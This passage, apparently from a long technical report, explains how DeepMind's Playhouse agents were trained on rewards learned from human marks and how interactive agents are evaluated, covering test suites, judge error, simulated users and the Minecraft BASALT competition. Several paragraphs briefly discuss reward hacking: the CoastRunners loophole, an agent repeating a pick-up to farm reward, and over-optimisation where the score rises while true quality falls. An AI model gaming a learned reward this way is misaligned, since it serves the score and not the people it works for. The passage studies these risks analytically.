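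The DeepMind team based this choice on experience with their own setup. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) later tested it directly in robotics, in *Event2Reward*. In their example, a cup slips from a robot's gripper on its way to a shelf. It is hard to put a number on how much progress remains, but there is clearly less than before the cup fell. They started from a reward model that had learned only from the timing of successful attempts, and trained it further in different ways. On four simulated tasks, the robots' average success rate over the course of training was 36.7 percent with comparisons of moments within an episode, 19.4 percent with comparisons of whole episodes, and 19.6 percent with no comparisons. There were only four tasks, and the robots also received a reward from the simulator for finishing, but the size of the difference supports the DeepMind team's choice.

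### The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The reward model turns the marks into numbers by means of the Bradley-Terry formula, with two moments of one episode in place of two attempts. The team called this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. Let U(x_t) be the network's estimate of how well things stand at moment t, given all the images and conversation so far. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the penalty in training is

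- −ln sigmoid(U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁)) if all the marks between them are positive,
- −ln sigmoid(U(x_t₁) − U(x_t₂)) if all the marks between them are negative,
- C × (U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁))² if there are no marks between them, where C is a constant.

Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The third line keeps the estimate steady while nothing notable happens. The formula in the body of the paper has a confusing sign, so the version here follows the pseudocode in the appendix.

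The reward for each step is the change in the estimate:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

One setter in the data asked the agent to take a tissue roll and put it on the bathtub. Suppose the trained network gives the following estimates:

| Moment | Utility | Reward since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not yet touched the roll | 0.5 | |
| It is holding the roll | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| The roll is on the bathtub | 2.5 | 0.8 |

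The rewards add up to 2.0, which is the final utility minus the initial one, 2.5 − 0.5. The values in between cancel out, however many there are. If the agent instead drops the roll in a corner and the utility falls to 0.2, the second reward is −1.5 and the total is −0.3, or 0.2 − 0.5. The formula also gives a 77 percent chance that a rater's mark for picking up the roll is positive, because the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77.

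This arrangement closes the loophole seen with the CoastRunners boat, because an agent that keeps picking up the roll and putting it back gains nothing overall. But the protection depends on accurate marks. The network estimates utility from the whole history of the episode, so if raters marked every pick-up but overlooked the drops, it could learn that utility rises with each repetition.

The utilities of different episodes also don't need a common zero, because the reward uses only differences within an episode. It therefore doesn't matter that marks within an episode can't show whether it began better than another one.

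The size of the differences matters, and comparisons don't always determine it. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model further on comparisons of moments alone, it ordered the moments correctly more often than their other versions did. But its estimates varied by only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to guide a robot. They needed the timing of successful attempts to set the scale. Their training formula required only a minimum gap between the estimates for two moments, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula ties the size of each gap to a probability, so the DeepMind model was probably less prone to this problem.

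A reward model can also learn from successful recordings to treat the passage of time as progress. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that score robots on 1,117 videos. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how far into the attempt each moment came more closely than the state of the task. The DeepMind team had two defences against this. Its training data included negative marks, which taught the network that things can get worse. In about a third of cases, the team also made an artificial failure from an episode by swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replacing the solver's words with unrelated ones. The video still showed the agent moving purposefully through the house, but its actions no longer matched the request.

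The team also tried a more obvious design, in which a network predicted at each moment whether a rater would make a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the prediction was used directly as the reward. Agents trained this way improved on imitation but did significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility. The network had to learn when a rater would click, which may be less useful than learning which of two moments is better.

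### Reinforcement learning with replayed setters

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people can be present for, so the team used a method they called setter-replay. The program takes a recorded episode, rebuilds the house as it was at the start, and replays everything the human setter did and typed. The agent can act differently from the original solver, and the reward model scores what it does. People's requests keep their original wording and context, and each recording can be used many times.

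The replayed setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter means, it may earn a reward, because raters marked such questions as progress. But the setter can't respond to the question, so the agent gets little practice in using answers. When the researchers tested agents with replayed setters in 2020, they left out requests to hand something over or to do two things in a row, because the setter would have had to respond.

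As an alternative, the team trained a second agent to imitate human setters and had it make up requests. Solvers trained with these artificial setters did as well in live interactions as those trained with replayed human setters. They did as well on an easier set of requests too, but worse on a set that people had designed to be difficult, possibly because an agent that imitates the average setter mostly makes typical requests.

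Reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained agent, and every training step combined the learned reward with imitation of human recordings. A small extra penalty discouraged the agent from changing when it spoke. These measures limited how much its behaviour could change in pursuit of a higher score.

The discount made the agent look only a short way ahead. If each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the total for a long episode is no longer just the final utility minus the initial one. It becomes

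(1 − γ) × [U(x₁) + γ U(x₂) + γ² U(x₃) + …] − U(x₀),

a weighted average of the utilities to come, minus the initial one. The team set γ to 0.96, at which the weights halve every 17 steps. If a step is one decision by the agent, and the agent made 3.75 decisions per second like the 2021 version, the weights halve every four and a half seconds. A moment a minute away counts for about one ten-thousandth as much as the next one. Such an agent learns to raise its utility quickly and keep it high. It can work towards a distant goal only if the reward model recognises the early steps as progress.

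### Success with live requests

The reward model's score for the agent rose throughout training, by similar amounts on episodes the agent had trained on and on ones it hadn't. This shows that the agent learned to get higher scores in unfamiliar situations, but not that people were any happier with it. To measure that, the team relied on tests that weren't used in training.

In one scripted task, called Position, the agent must put one named object next to another, and a program checks the result. Agents trained only by imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled their success rate. Across six scripted tasks, the agent trained with this reward also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (165 million against 71 million), so a moderately larger network would not have produced the same gain.

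The team cared most about live evaluation, in which people gave the agent about three and a half requests per five-minute episode and judged each result themselves. The agent succeeded 89 percent of the time. The paper gives this as 93 percent of the human success rate in one place and 92 percent in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96 or 97 percent of the time. The agent therefore failed roughly three times as often as they did. It also finished tasks faster than the imitation agent.

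In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the same team reported that people tend to give easier instructions to less competent agents. The comparison with human solvers may therefore make the agent look slightly better than it was. The same tendency would also shrink the measured gap between the new agent and the weaker imitation agent, so the improvement from reinforcement learning was probably real and may have been larger than measured.

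Verdicts on ordinary requests also become less informative as an agent improves. At a success rate of 89 percent, the formula for H gives about half a bit per verdict. The team therefore built a harder version of its Standardised Test Suite, in which agents take over recorded situations and people judge the results. The harder version used 162 situations from episodes where setters had tried to trick the agent. One setter said "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", and another asked the agent to break a plate. People again rated the agent with the learned reward significantly higher than the imitation agents, including the larger one.

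### The agents trained on scripted rewards

The team trained other agents on the six scripted tasks, with the programs that checked success as the reward. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on the 162 situations with people's own requests, which suggests that the human marks mattered and that not just any reinforcement learning would have helped.

The checking programs were imperfect even for the tasks they covered. If the task is to name an object's colour, the agent might answer "cyan", "light blue" or "sky blue", and the programmer has to foresee all of them. In the 2021 work, correcting how the program scored counting questions changed the result by up to 30 percent. For lifting tasks, the programmer must decide how high the solver has to lift an object for it to count, and whether that height should differ for something like a table. An agent trained on such a program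 learns these decisions along with the task.

But the larger cause was probably lack of variety. The scripted agents practised six kinds of request in fixed wording, while the others practised on a vast number of real ones. The experiment changed both the source of the reward and the range of tasks, so it can't separate their effects. It is good evidence that training on easily programmed rewards is a poor substitute for training on what people actually ask, but weaker evidence that human judgement beats a program on the same requests. To test that second claim, the team would have needed either a reward model trained only on the six scripted tasks or a checking program for each of many human requests. DeepMind later moved towards the second option with *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), an agent that still trained in the Playhouse, among other virtual worlds, and learned partly from tasks that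 people suggested and programs checked.

### Two rounds of building towers

Once an agent has improved, people can play with the new version, mark its behaviour and train a better reward model on those marks. The team tried this with one kind of request, building a tower. Setters still had to say which tower they wanted, such as one made of books or one in a particular room.

In the first round, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and used the marks to train a reward model and a new agent. In the second, they collected another 66,000 episodes with that new agent, added them to the first set and trained both again from the imitation-trained starting point. DeepMind gives the success rates:

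| Solver | Share of towers judged successful |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 0.28 |
| Agent after round 1 | 0.57 |
| People | 0.61 |
| Agent after round 2 | 0.72 |

The agent eventually built towers more successfully than the people it first learned to imitate, which imitation alone probably would not have achieved. That comparison is with the average participant, though. In its work on testing, the team found that some participants were clumsy with the controls and some raters failed others' work for small faults. On another set of requests, average participants succeeded about 73 percent of the time and experts close to 100 percent.

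It is also unclear why the second round helped. Both networks were retrained from scratch, so the gain can't come from training the first agent for longer. The reward model had been trained on the improved agent's behaviour, including mistakes that the imitation agent never got far enough to make, but also on more than twice as many episodes. The team would have had to collect all 121,000 episodes with the imitation agent to tell which mattered.

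If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, people spent about 10,000 hours playing with agents that were learning to build towers, and others then had to mark the recordings. The backflip had taken less than an hour of comparisons, but it was one movement by one robot, while the towers varied with the request, the room and the objects available. DeepMind says the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction. The team hoped that starting from large models trained on internet data would greatly reduce this amount.

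### Unfamiliar behaviour, short-sighted marks and long tasks

Part of the human effort is needed because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters saw. In the 2020 work, the researchers trained a network on verdicts about human solvers and then had it judge both people and agents. They measured its accuracy on successes and on failures separately and averaged the two, so that guessing would score 50 percent. It scored 82 percent on people but only 62 percent on their best agent, while human raters scored about 90 percent. As an agent changes, its behaviour becomes less like what its reward model learned from, so people have to provide new marks. In the tower experiment, people did this twice for one task. Doing it for everything people might ask would take far more work.

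The marks may favour immediate progress over the final goal. Raters find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and the training formula gives every mark equal weight, whether the solver has picked up the duck or finished the job. Suppose someone asks for a toy at the bottom of a full box. The quickest way to get it may be to tip everything onto the floor, but a rater following the instructions might well mark that as a regression. The team warned that an agent could learn to avoid such steps even when they are the only way to the goal. Judging whole tasks would avoid this, but the agent would have less to learn from, because people would give one verdict per task instead of several marks.

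The agents improved less at answering questions than at movement. Imitation may already have taught them most of what they could learn about short answers, or the replayed setters may have limited their improvement. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they provide little evidence about conversation in which each side has to respond to the other.

The experiments also don't show what would happen if an agent tried much harder to raise its score. The score and the human verdicts improved together, which is encouraging. But the agent was small, it kept imitating people throughout, and most of its tasks offered few opportunities for deception. Over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, usually appears after more optimisation than this. A stronger agent might find behaviour that no rater has ever seen and that the reward model scores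 as progress.

A further limit is that most requests in the Playhouse took well under a minute. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that worked for more than 27 hours to defeat the game's final dragon and died 605 times along the way. A rater with the Playhouse instructions would probably have marked each death as negative, and would have had trouble telling which deaths were part of a plan that was working. The dragon's defeat made the outcome obvious. When a day-long task has no such clear ending, people must judge either the finished result or many intermediate steps whose value they can't yet see, and the Playhouse experiments tested neither.

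## Studies comparing live judgement, recorded judgement and scripted tests

The Playhouse researchers trusted live evaluation most, but it was slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, they looked for a cheaper measure that would rank agents in the same order. They tried three: how well an agent predicts recorded human actions, how often it passes scripted tests, and how people judge recordings of it in a fixed set of situations. They called the last method the Standardised Test Suite.

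### Why live scores are unsteady

DeepMind ran about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or 183 hours of interaction, for each agent it evaluated live. At 3.5 requests per episode, that makes about 7,700 verdicts. If an agent's true success rate is 70 percent and the verdicts are independent, chance would typically move its score by half a percentage point.

Participants are a larger source of uncertainty. They choose different tasks, and scores vary between participants and even between sessions with the same participant. Requests also change as participants get used to the agents, and weaker agents get somewhat easier requests.

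Suppose agent A succeeds at 90 percent of easy requests and 60 percent of hard ones, and agent B at 80 and 50 percent. On any fixed mixture of requests, A scores ten points higher. If half of A's requests are hard but only a quarter of B's are, A scores 75 percent and B 72.5 percent. If only a tenth of B's requests are hard, B scores 77 percent, more than A. DeepMind describes the actual shift in requests as subtle, so such reversals are probably rare, but a difference of two or three points between live scores may mean very little.

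### Predicting human actions

An agent trained by imitation has a readily available measure of quality, the log probability its policy gives to what a human player did next, averaged over recordings kept out of training. This measure's rank correlation with live evaluation was only 0.46.

One reason is that the average, like imitation, gives every moment equal weight, and at most moments people in the Playhouse do nothing. DeepMind gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the junction matters. An agent that walks up the corridor as a person would and then turns the wrong way fails the task, even though it has made only one bad prediction among many good ones.

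In the 2020 experiments in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, two agents that earned an extra reward for human-like play predicted human actions less well than a similar agent without that reward. Yet raters judged the two agents successful on 47 and 57 percent of recorded requests, compared with 37 percent for the other agent.

### Scripted tests and benchmarks

Scripted tests did better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. They measure whether the agent completes a task, but only for tasks that someone has programmed. An agent that can't speak could still do well on a test of moving objects.

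The rules can also differ from what people mean. In the 2020 version, an agent passed the lifting test if it raised the right object above one metre without picking up a wrong one, and the positioning test if it put one object within a metre of another. When people took these tests without knowing how they were doing, they passed 93 percent of the lifting tests but only 65 percent of the positioning tests and 73 percent of the questions about colour. On ordinary requests, human raters judged more than 90 percent of people's attempts successful. Some of the difference must come from clumsiness, but DeepMind also found that people's ideas of when they had finished didn't always match the program's rules.

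*AgentRewardBench* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Experts judged more than 1,300 attempts by agents that use websites, and rule-based checks rejected many attempts that the experts considered valid. These rejections distort a ranking when they penalise some agents more than others, for example because one agent more often reaches the goal in a way the programmer didn't foresee.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks with live ratings of a coding agent, OpenHands. Programmers used the agent for their own work and rated it from one to five stars, while the researchers varied the language model behind it. For each of seven kinds of task, the paper compared the difference in ratings between two models with the difference in their scores on a related benchmark. The correlation was 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet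 4, but slightly negative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, while users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. Seven points are too few to establish a correlation, and some kinds of task may have had only a few dozen ratings. Still, the result gives little reason to choose between two good models by benchmark alone.

A program can also check the outcome correctly but miss much of what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop and rated the agent that served them. The benchmark's program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Its results were only weakly related to people's ratings, which also covered things like how much effort the conversation took and whether they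 would use the agent again.

### The Standardised Test Suite

To build the suite, the Playhouse researchers went through a month of recordings of people playing together, which they had not used for training. They defined 16 categories of request, such as lifting, arranging and yes-or-no questions, and chose ten scenarios for each, from easy to hard.

In one scenario, the setter types "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". As in setter-replay, a program rebuilds the house and replays the recording, but it also makes the agent repeat the human solver's actions up to a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction. The agent then acts on its own for a fixed time. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it, while another picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion.

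Each agent makes ten attempts at each scenario, for a total of 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600. People then watch the videos, which they can skip back and forth through, and mark the first moment of success or failure. The researchers score and rank the agents by their share of successes.

A judge doesn't have to think of a request or wait while the agent crosses the room. DeepMind found that the suite needed less than a sixth of the human time, under 31 hours per agent, or little more than a minute per attempt.

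| Measure | Human time per agent | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | None | 0.46 |
| Scripted tests | None, once programmed | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Under 31 hours | 0.81 |
| Live evaluation | About 183 hours | |

The suite produces far fewer verdicts than live evaluation, but it tests all agents on the same 160 situations, so a weak agent can't benefit from easier requests.

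These correlations are imprecise, because the significance levels DeepMind reports imply that only about 19 agents were compared. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite and from 0.25 to 0.85 for scripted tests. The suite is probably the better predictor, but 19 agents are too few to be sure. On the other hand, live scores are noisy, so even a perfect measure of ability would have had a correlation below 1 with them.

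With the suite, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25 percent fewer annotators. The team tested more than 500 agents, and scores improved by 24 percent. Some of that improvement may apply only to these 160 situations, since the researchers kept using them to compare designs.

A simple success rate also rewards guessing. An agent without vision did reasonably well on the suite's questions, presumably because many had only a few likely answers, but it failed nearly all the instructions that required movement.

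### The arithmetic of judge error

The suite's judges also watched reference episodes for which the team knew the right answer, and they got close to 90 percent of these right (averaging their accuracy on successes and on failures). Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time on both, and an agent's true success rate is p. The judge passes 90 percent of the successes and, by mistake, 10 percent of the failures. The observed success rate is therefore

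0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

An agent that truly succeeds 70 percent of the time scores 66 percent, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 58 percent. The scores still rank the agents correctly, but the difference shrinks from ten points to eight. The number of verdicts needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so researchers need about 1.6 times as many (1/0.8²).

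If they know the judge's error rates, they can also correct the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the judge's accuracy on successes and q₀ its accuracy on failures. With both at 0.9, an observed rate of 0.66 gives 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two accuracies from a calibration set, a sample of attempts with known answers. The suite's reference episodes could do the same job.

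When the judge is weak, the correction's denominator is small, so slight errors in the estimated accuracies produce large errors in the result (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Using the same calibration for several agents also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them, which may well be false if a better agent fails in ways that are harder to see.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a commercial transaction agent. If a judge catches a fifth of all failures and never raises a false alarm, a reported failure rate of 2 percent implies a true rate of 10 percent. A reported rate of zero gives almost no information about the true rate, because no correction can recover failures that the judge never flags.

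### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Another remedy is to ask several people. If five judges are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.99.

DeepMind later collected five ratings per video for SIMA 2, but people who watch the same video are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10 percent of attempts, and half of those errors come from attempts that fool everyone, perhaps because the camera never shows that a cup is lying on its side. The majority will be wrong about that 5 percent of attempts however many judges there are, so five judges will be right only about 95 percent of the time.

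Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect for AI judges. Nine language models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and used a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority was right on 72 percent of the pairs, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. On 51 of the pairs, all nine models were wrong.

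Human judges shared fewer errors. Across three such collections of sentences, Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes. By the same formula, five people's labels would be worth three to four. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging sentences is very different from watching an agent and the human estimate counts anyone who disagreed with the majority as mistaken. They suggest that extra human ratings are worth more than extra AI ratings, though less than the simple calculation implies.

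### Why average people scored 73 percent

Average participants scored only about 73 percent on the suite, while experts came close to 100. To find out why, the team reviewed a random sample of 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures.

| Source of the failure | Reason | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was imprecise or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
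| Player | Could not control the robot | 2 |
| Judge | Was too strict | 15 |
| Judge | Found the result ambiguous | 15 |
| Judge | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

Players were responsible for 59 of the failures and judges for 41. Strict judges failed a solver for typing something unnecessary in the chat, or for making a row of potted plants that lay on their sides. Most of the ambiguous cases involved colours, such as shades of pink and off-white, or the number of objects when some were out of sight.

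If the sample is typical, judging errors account for about 11 of the 27 percentage points that average participants lost, and their play accounts for the other 16. More generous judges would then have given them about 84 percent. That figure may be slightly high, because the team did not review attempts marked as successes, and some of those must have been failures. It also depends on taste, because only 11 of the 41 judging errors were plain mistakes. The rest involved questions on which reasonable people can disagree, such as whether toppled plants make a row.

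The experts' result shows that the formula 0.1 + 0.8p is too simple. If judges rejected one success in ten however well the player had done the task, nobody could score above 90 percent. This implies that judges rarely reject clean successes, and that most of their errors probably involve untidy or borderline attempts. A skilled player can avoid such attempts by setting the plants upright.

DeepMind's agents eventually matched the average human score on the suite, which for these reasons is well below what a skilled player can do.

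### Agreement in recent studies

People who judge today's agents agree about as often. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four of nine graduate students watched each of 931 attempts by agents that operate phones. On average, pairs of students agreed on whether an attempt succeeded 88.4 percent of the time. If two judges are each right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 88.4 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 94 percent of the time. Their real accuracy could be lower, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

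Detailed criteria seem to help judges agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people used criteria written for each case to judge whether computer-using agents had acted safely, and they agreed on 210 of 216 attempts. But safety under written criteria is a narrower question than whether a user got what they wanted. Writing criteria for each case also brings back part of the work that human judgement was meant to avoid.

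Many disagreements are about what the request required. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared AI judges with people on 126 attempts by agents that operate a screen, and the main judge agreed with the people 91 percent of the time. In one disputed case, a person and a GPT model accepted an answer that the agent had taken from search results, while Qwen and Gemini models rejected it because the agent had not opened the city's own alerts page. The person who made the request can settle such a disagreement, but someone watching a recording can only guess what was required.

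Agreement also depends on what the judge sees. In the same study, AI judges agreed with people on 89 to 97 percent of attempts when given evidence already extracted from the screenshots, but on only 58 to 72 percent when given the screenshots themselves. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports 89 percent agreement between an AI judge and people on 128 phone tasks, compared with about half expected by chance. These results come from recordings, and none shows how often an outside judge agrees with the user who set the task.

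### Networks trained to predict verdicts

A network that predicts human verdicts could save most of the time people spend judging. DeepMind's first attempts were the evaluation models in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The best one, the network that judged people better than agents, estimated the probability of success from the instruction and 32 evenly spaced video frames. Raters had passed 93 percent of the human attempts it learned from, so a model could have been right 93 percent of the time by always predicting success. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on equal numbers of successes and failures. They also trained it to distinguish a video's real instruction from one taken from another episode.

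Its accuracy on the best agent's attempts, averaged over successes and failures, was only 62 percent. One difficulty was that human recordings usually ended soon after the task was done, while the agent's ran for a fixed time. Yet its estimates of each agent's overall success rate on instructions were close to human estimates and explained 92 percent of the variation between agents.

These results are compatible because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 57 of 100 attempts, and the model passes 39 of the successes and 18 of the failures. Its estimate of the success rate is correct, at 57 percent, but the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures is only 63 percent. Such a model can be useful for ranking agents and still be a bad source of reward, because training depends on whether it judges each attempt correctly.

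The 92 percent figure is also flattering, because the comparison ranged from agents that behaved almost at random to human players, two extremes that are easy to tell apart, and because the researchers had used verdicts on two earlier agents to choose the model. An early version for question-answering was clearly worse and overestimated how often agents succeeded.

### Resets and setters who can't respond

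The Standardised Test Suite requires an environment that a program can restore exactly. This took considerable engineering even in the simulated Playhouse and is hardly feasible in a real kitchen. However, the suite can test agents that are too slow for live use. DeepMind's largest agent was one of these, so the team couldn't check its high score against live evaluation.

The setter stands still after the agent takes over, because the recorded actions may no longer make sense. As with setter-replay in training, this rules out real conversation and requests to hand something over. The researchers suggested splitting conversations into one-turn scenarios, but in a real conversation an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier replies. They also suggested letting a trained agent play the setter.

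Language models now often play the user in tests of customer-service agents, but an agent's score can depend on which model is used. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then recruited real people for 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulations. Selection probably explains some of both changes, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent may fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes complete. But selection can't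 explain why the agent succeeded in 51 percent of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and only 39 percent of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with one simulated customer would not reveal that difference.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones. The simulated customers gave complete information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with real customers. Replacing a task setter who doesn't reply with a simulated one makes conversation possible, but the score then depends on who is asking, as it does in live evaluation.

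## Competitions and robot trials judged by side-by-side comparison

Free-form episodes in the Playhouse were too different for people to compare. People can compare two agents that attempt the same task from the same starting point, and two projects have ranked agents this way. For the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, the organisers wrote four tasks for the video game Minecraft, and people judged pairs of videos. In RoboArena, a network of robotics laboratories, each evaluator invents a task, runs two unnamed policies on a real robot arm, and judges the results on the spot.

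### Four Minecraft tasks in words

BASALT is short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Teams received recordings of people doing each task and a description in plain English, but no reward function. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the 2022 wording, which asked the agent to:

- find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the game inside it (3 minutes);
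- build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it, where ending the game counts as taking the picture (5 minutes);
- build a pen next to a village house, with at least two animals of one kind inside, without harming the village (5 minutes);
- build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and again without harm, then turn round slowly to give a tour of it (12 minutes).

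Parts of this are easy to program, such as counting the pigs inside a fence. But nobody has a formula for a beautiful waterfall or the style of a village, and "harm" included things like taking animals from existing pens.

The organisers ran every agent in a set of test worlds. A judge then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and either picked the better attempt or called a draw. Most agents got only part of the way through a task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the competition's data, argues that a half-finished attempt is hard to score consistently without another to compare it with.

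### TrueSkill ratings

The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses for online games, to turn the matches into a ranking. It keeps two numbers for each agent, an estimate of its skill and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty. In its model, an agent's performance in a match is its skill plus random variation, and the better performance wins. After each match, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise the winner's estimate and lower the loser's, by more when the result is surprising or the agent's skill is still uncertain.

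With the usual starting values, a new agent has a skill estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If it beats another new agent, and draws are ignored, its estimate rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. In 2022 the BASALT program used these standard deviations to choose which pair of agents to show next, so that each verdict would reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. The Elo system used in chess updates ratings in much the same way but does not track uncertainty.

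Each agent had a separate rating for each task. To combine them, the organisers converted a rating x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, and then averaged the four results. The minimum of 1 matters when every agent fails in much the same way. Without it, differences that were mostly noise would have counted as much as real ones on another task.

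### Three winners with three methods

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. Shah and colleagues give these scores for the top three and for an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which the organisers supplied as a baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
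| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS divided each task into stages and programmed some of them by hand. A network trained on about 82,000 labelled images identified whether the agent was looking at a cave, a mountain or an animal, and another network, trained by imitation, controlled its walking. Team obsidian used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recordings what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Its agent's memory helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the game instead of wandering off. NotYourRL trained a network by imitation to estimate the value of each action.

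Each of the three did well on a different task, which Shah and colleagues took as a sign that the tasks tested different abilities. The teams' results varied by task, so the overall winner depended on which tasks the organisers chose. Without the waterfall task, KAIROS would have come fourth on the published scores.

The order of the top three was uncertain. The judges called a draw in 80 percent of matches, and Shah and colleagues thought that repeating the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order, even though the first evaluation had used thousands of comparisons. A public leaderboard that ran during the competition used far fewer comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Hardly anyone made progress on the house-building task, so comparisons on that task provided little information.

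### A reward model that was accurate but not useful

NotYourRL had also trained a reward model to predict which of two clips a judge would prefer. The model was right more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent on its predictions made no visible difference to the agent's behaviour. The team left this training step out of its final entry.

The team ran short of time, so it labelled those clips with three rules instead of human judgements: a clip of a person beats a clip of an agent, a clip of a trained agent beats a clip of random play, and a later clip beats an earlier one. A network could predict these labels by recognising human play or detecting how far the episode had got, without learning what makes a good animal pen. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the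 task. They expected real human feedback to work better. The result is therefore not evidence against training on human preferences, but it does show that a reward model's accuracy is a poor measure of whether it has learned the task when the test pairs can be told apart by cues other than how well the task was done.

None of the top teams in 2021 collected human feedback while training their agents. In 2022 the winning team, GoUp, relied on image recognition and hand-written scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. The second-placed team's agent searched recordings of human play for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person had done, a method that *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) develops further. Two teams that worked on learning from human preferences, KABasalt and KAIROS, finished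 slightly below the imitation baseline, although both won research prizes. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback when the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, whereas the Playhouse raters had marked about 30,000 hours of play. BASALT therefore provides much better evidence about judging agents by comparison than about training them on those judgements.

### What the 2022 judges did

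For the second competition, the organisers replaced a small pool of contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs. Workers needed at least 10,000 previously accepted jobs, had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, and had to justify every verdict in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the justifications and removed 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text.

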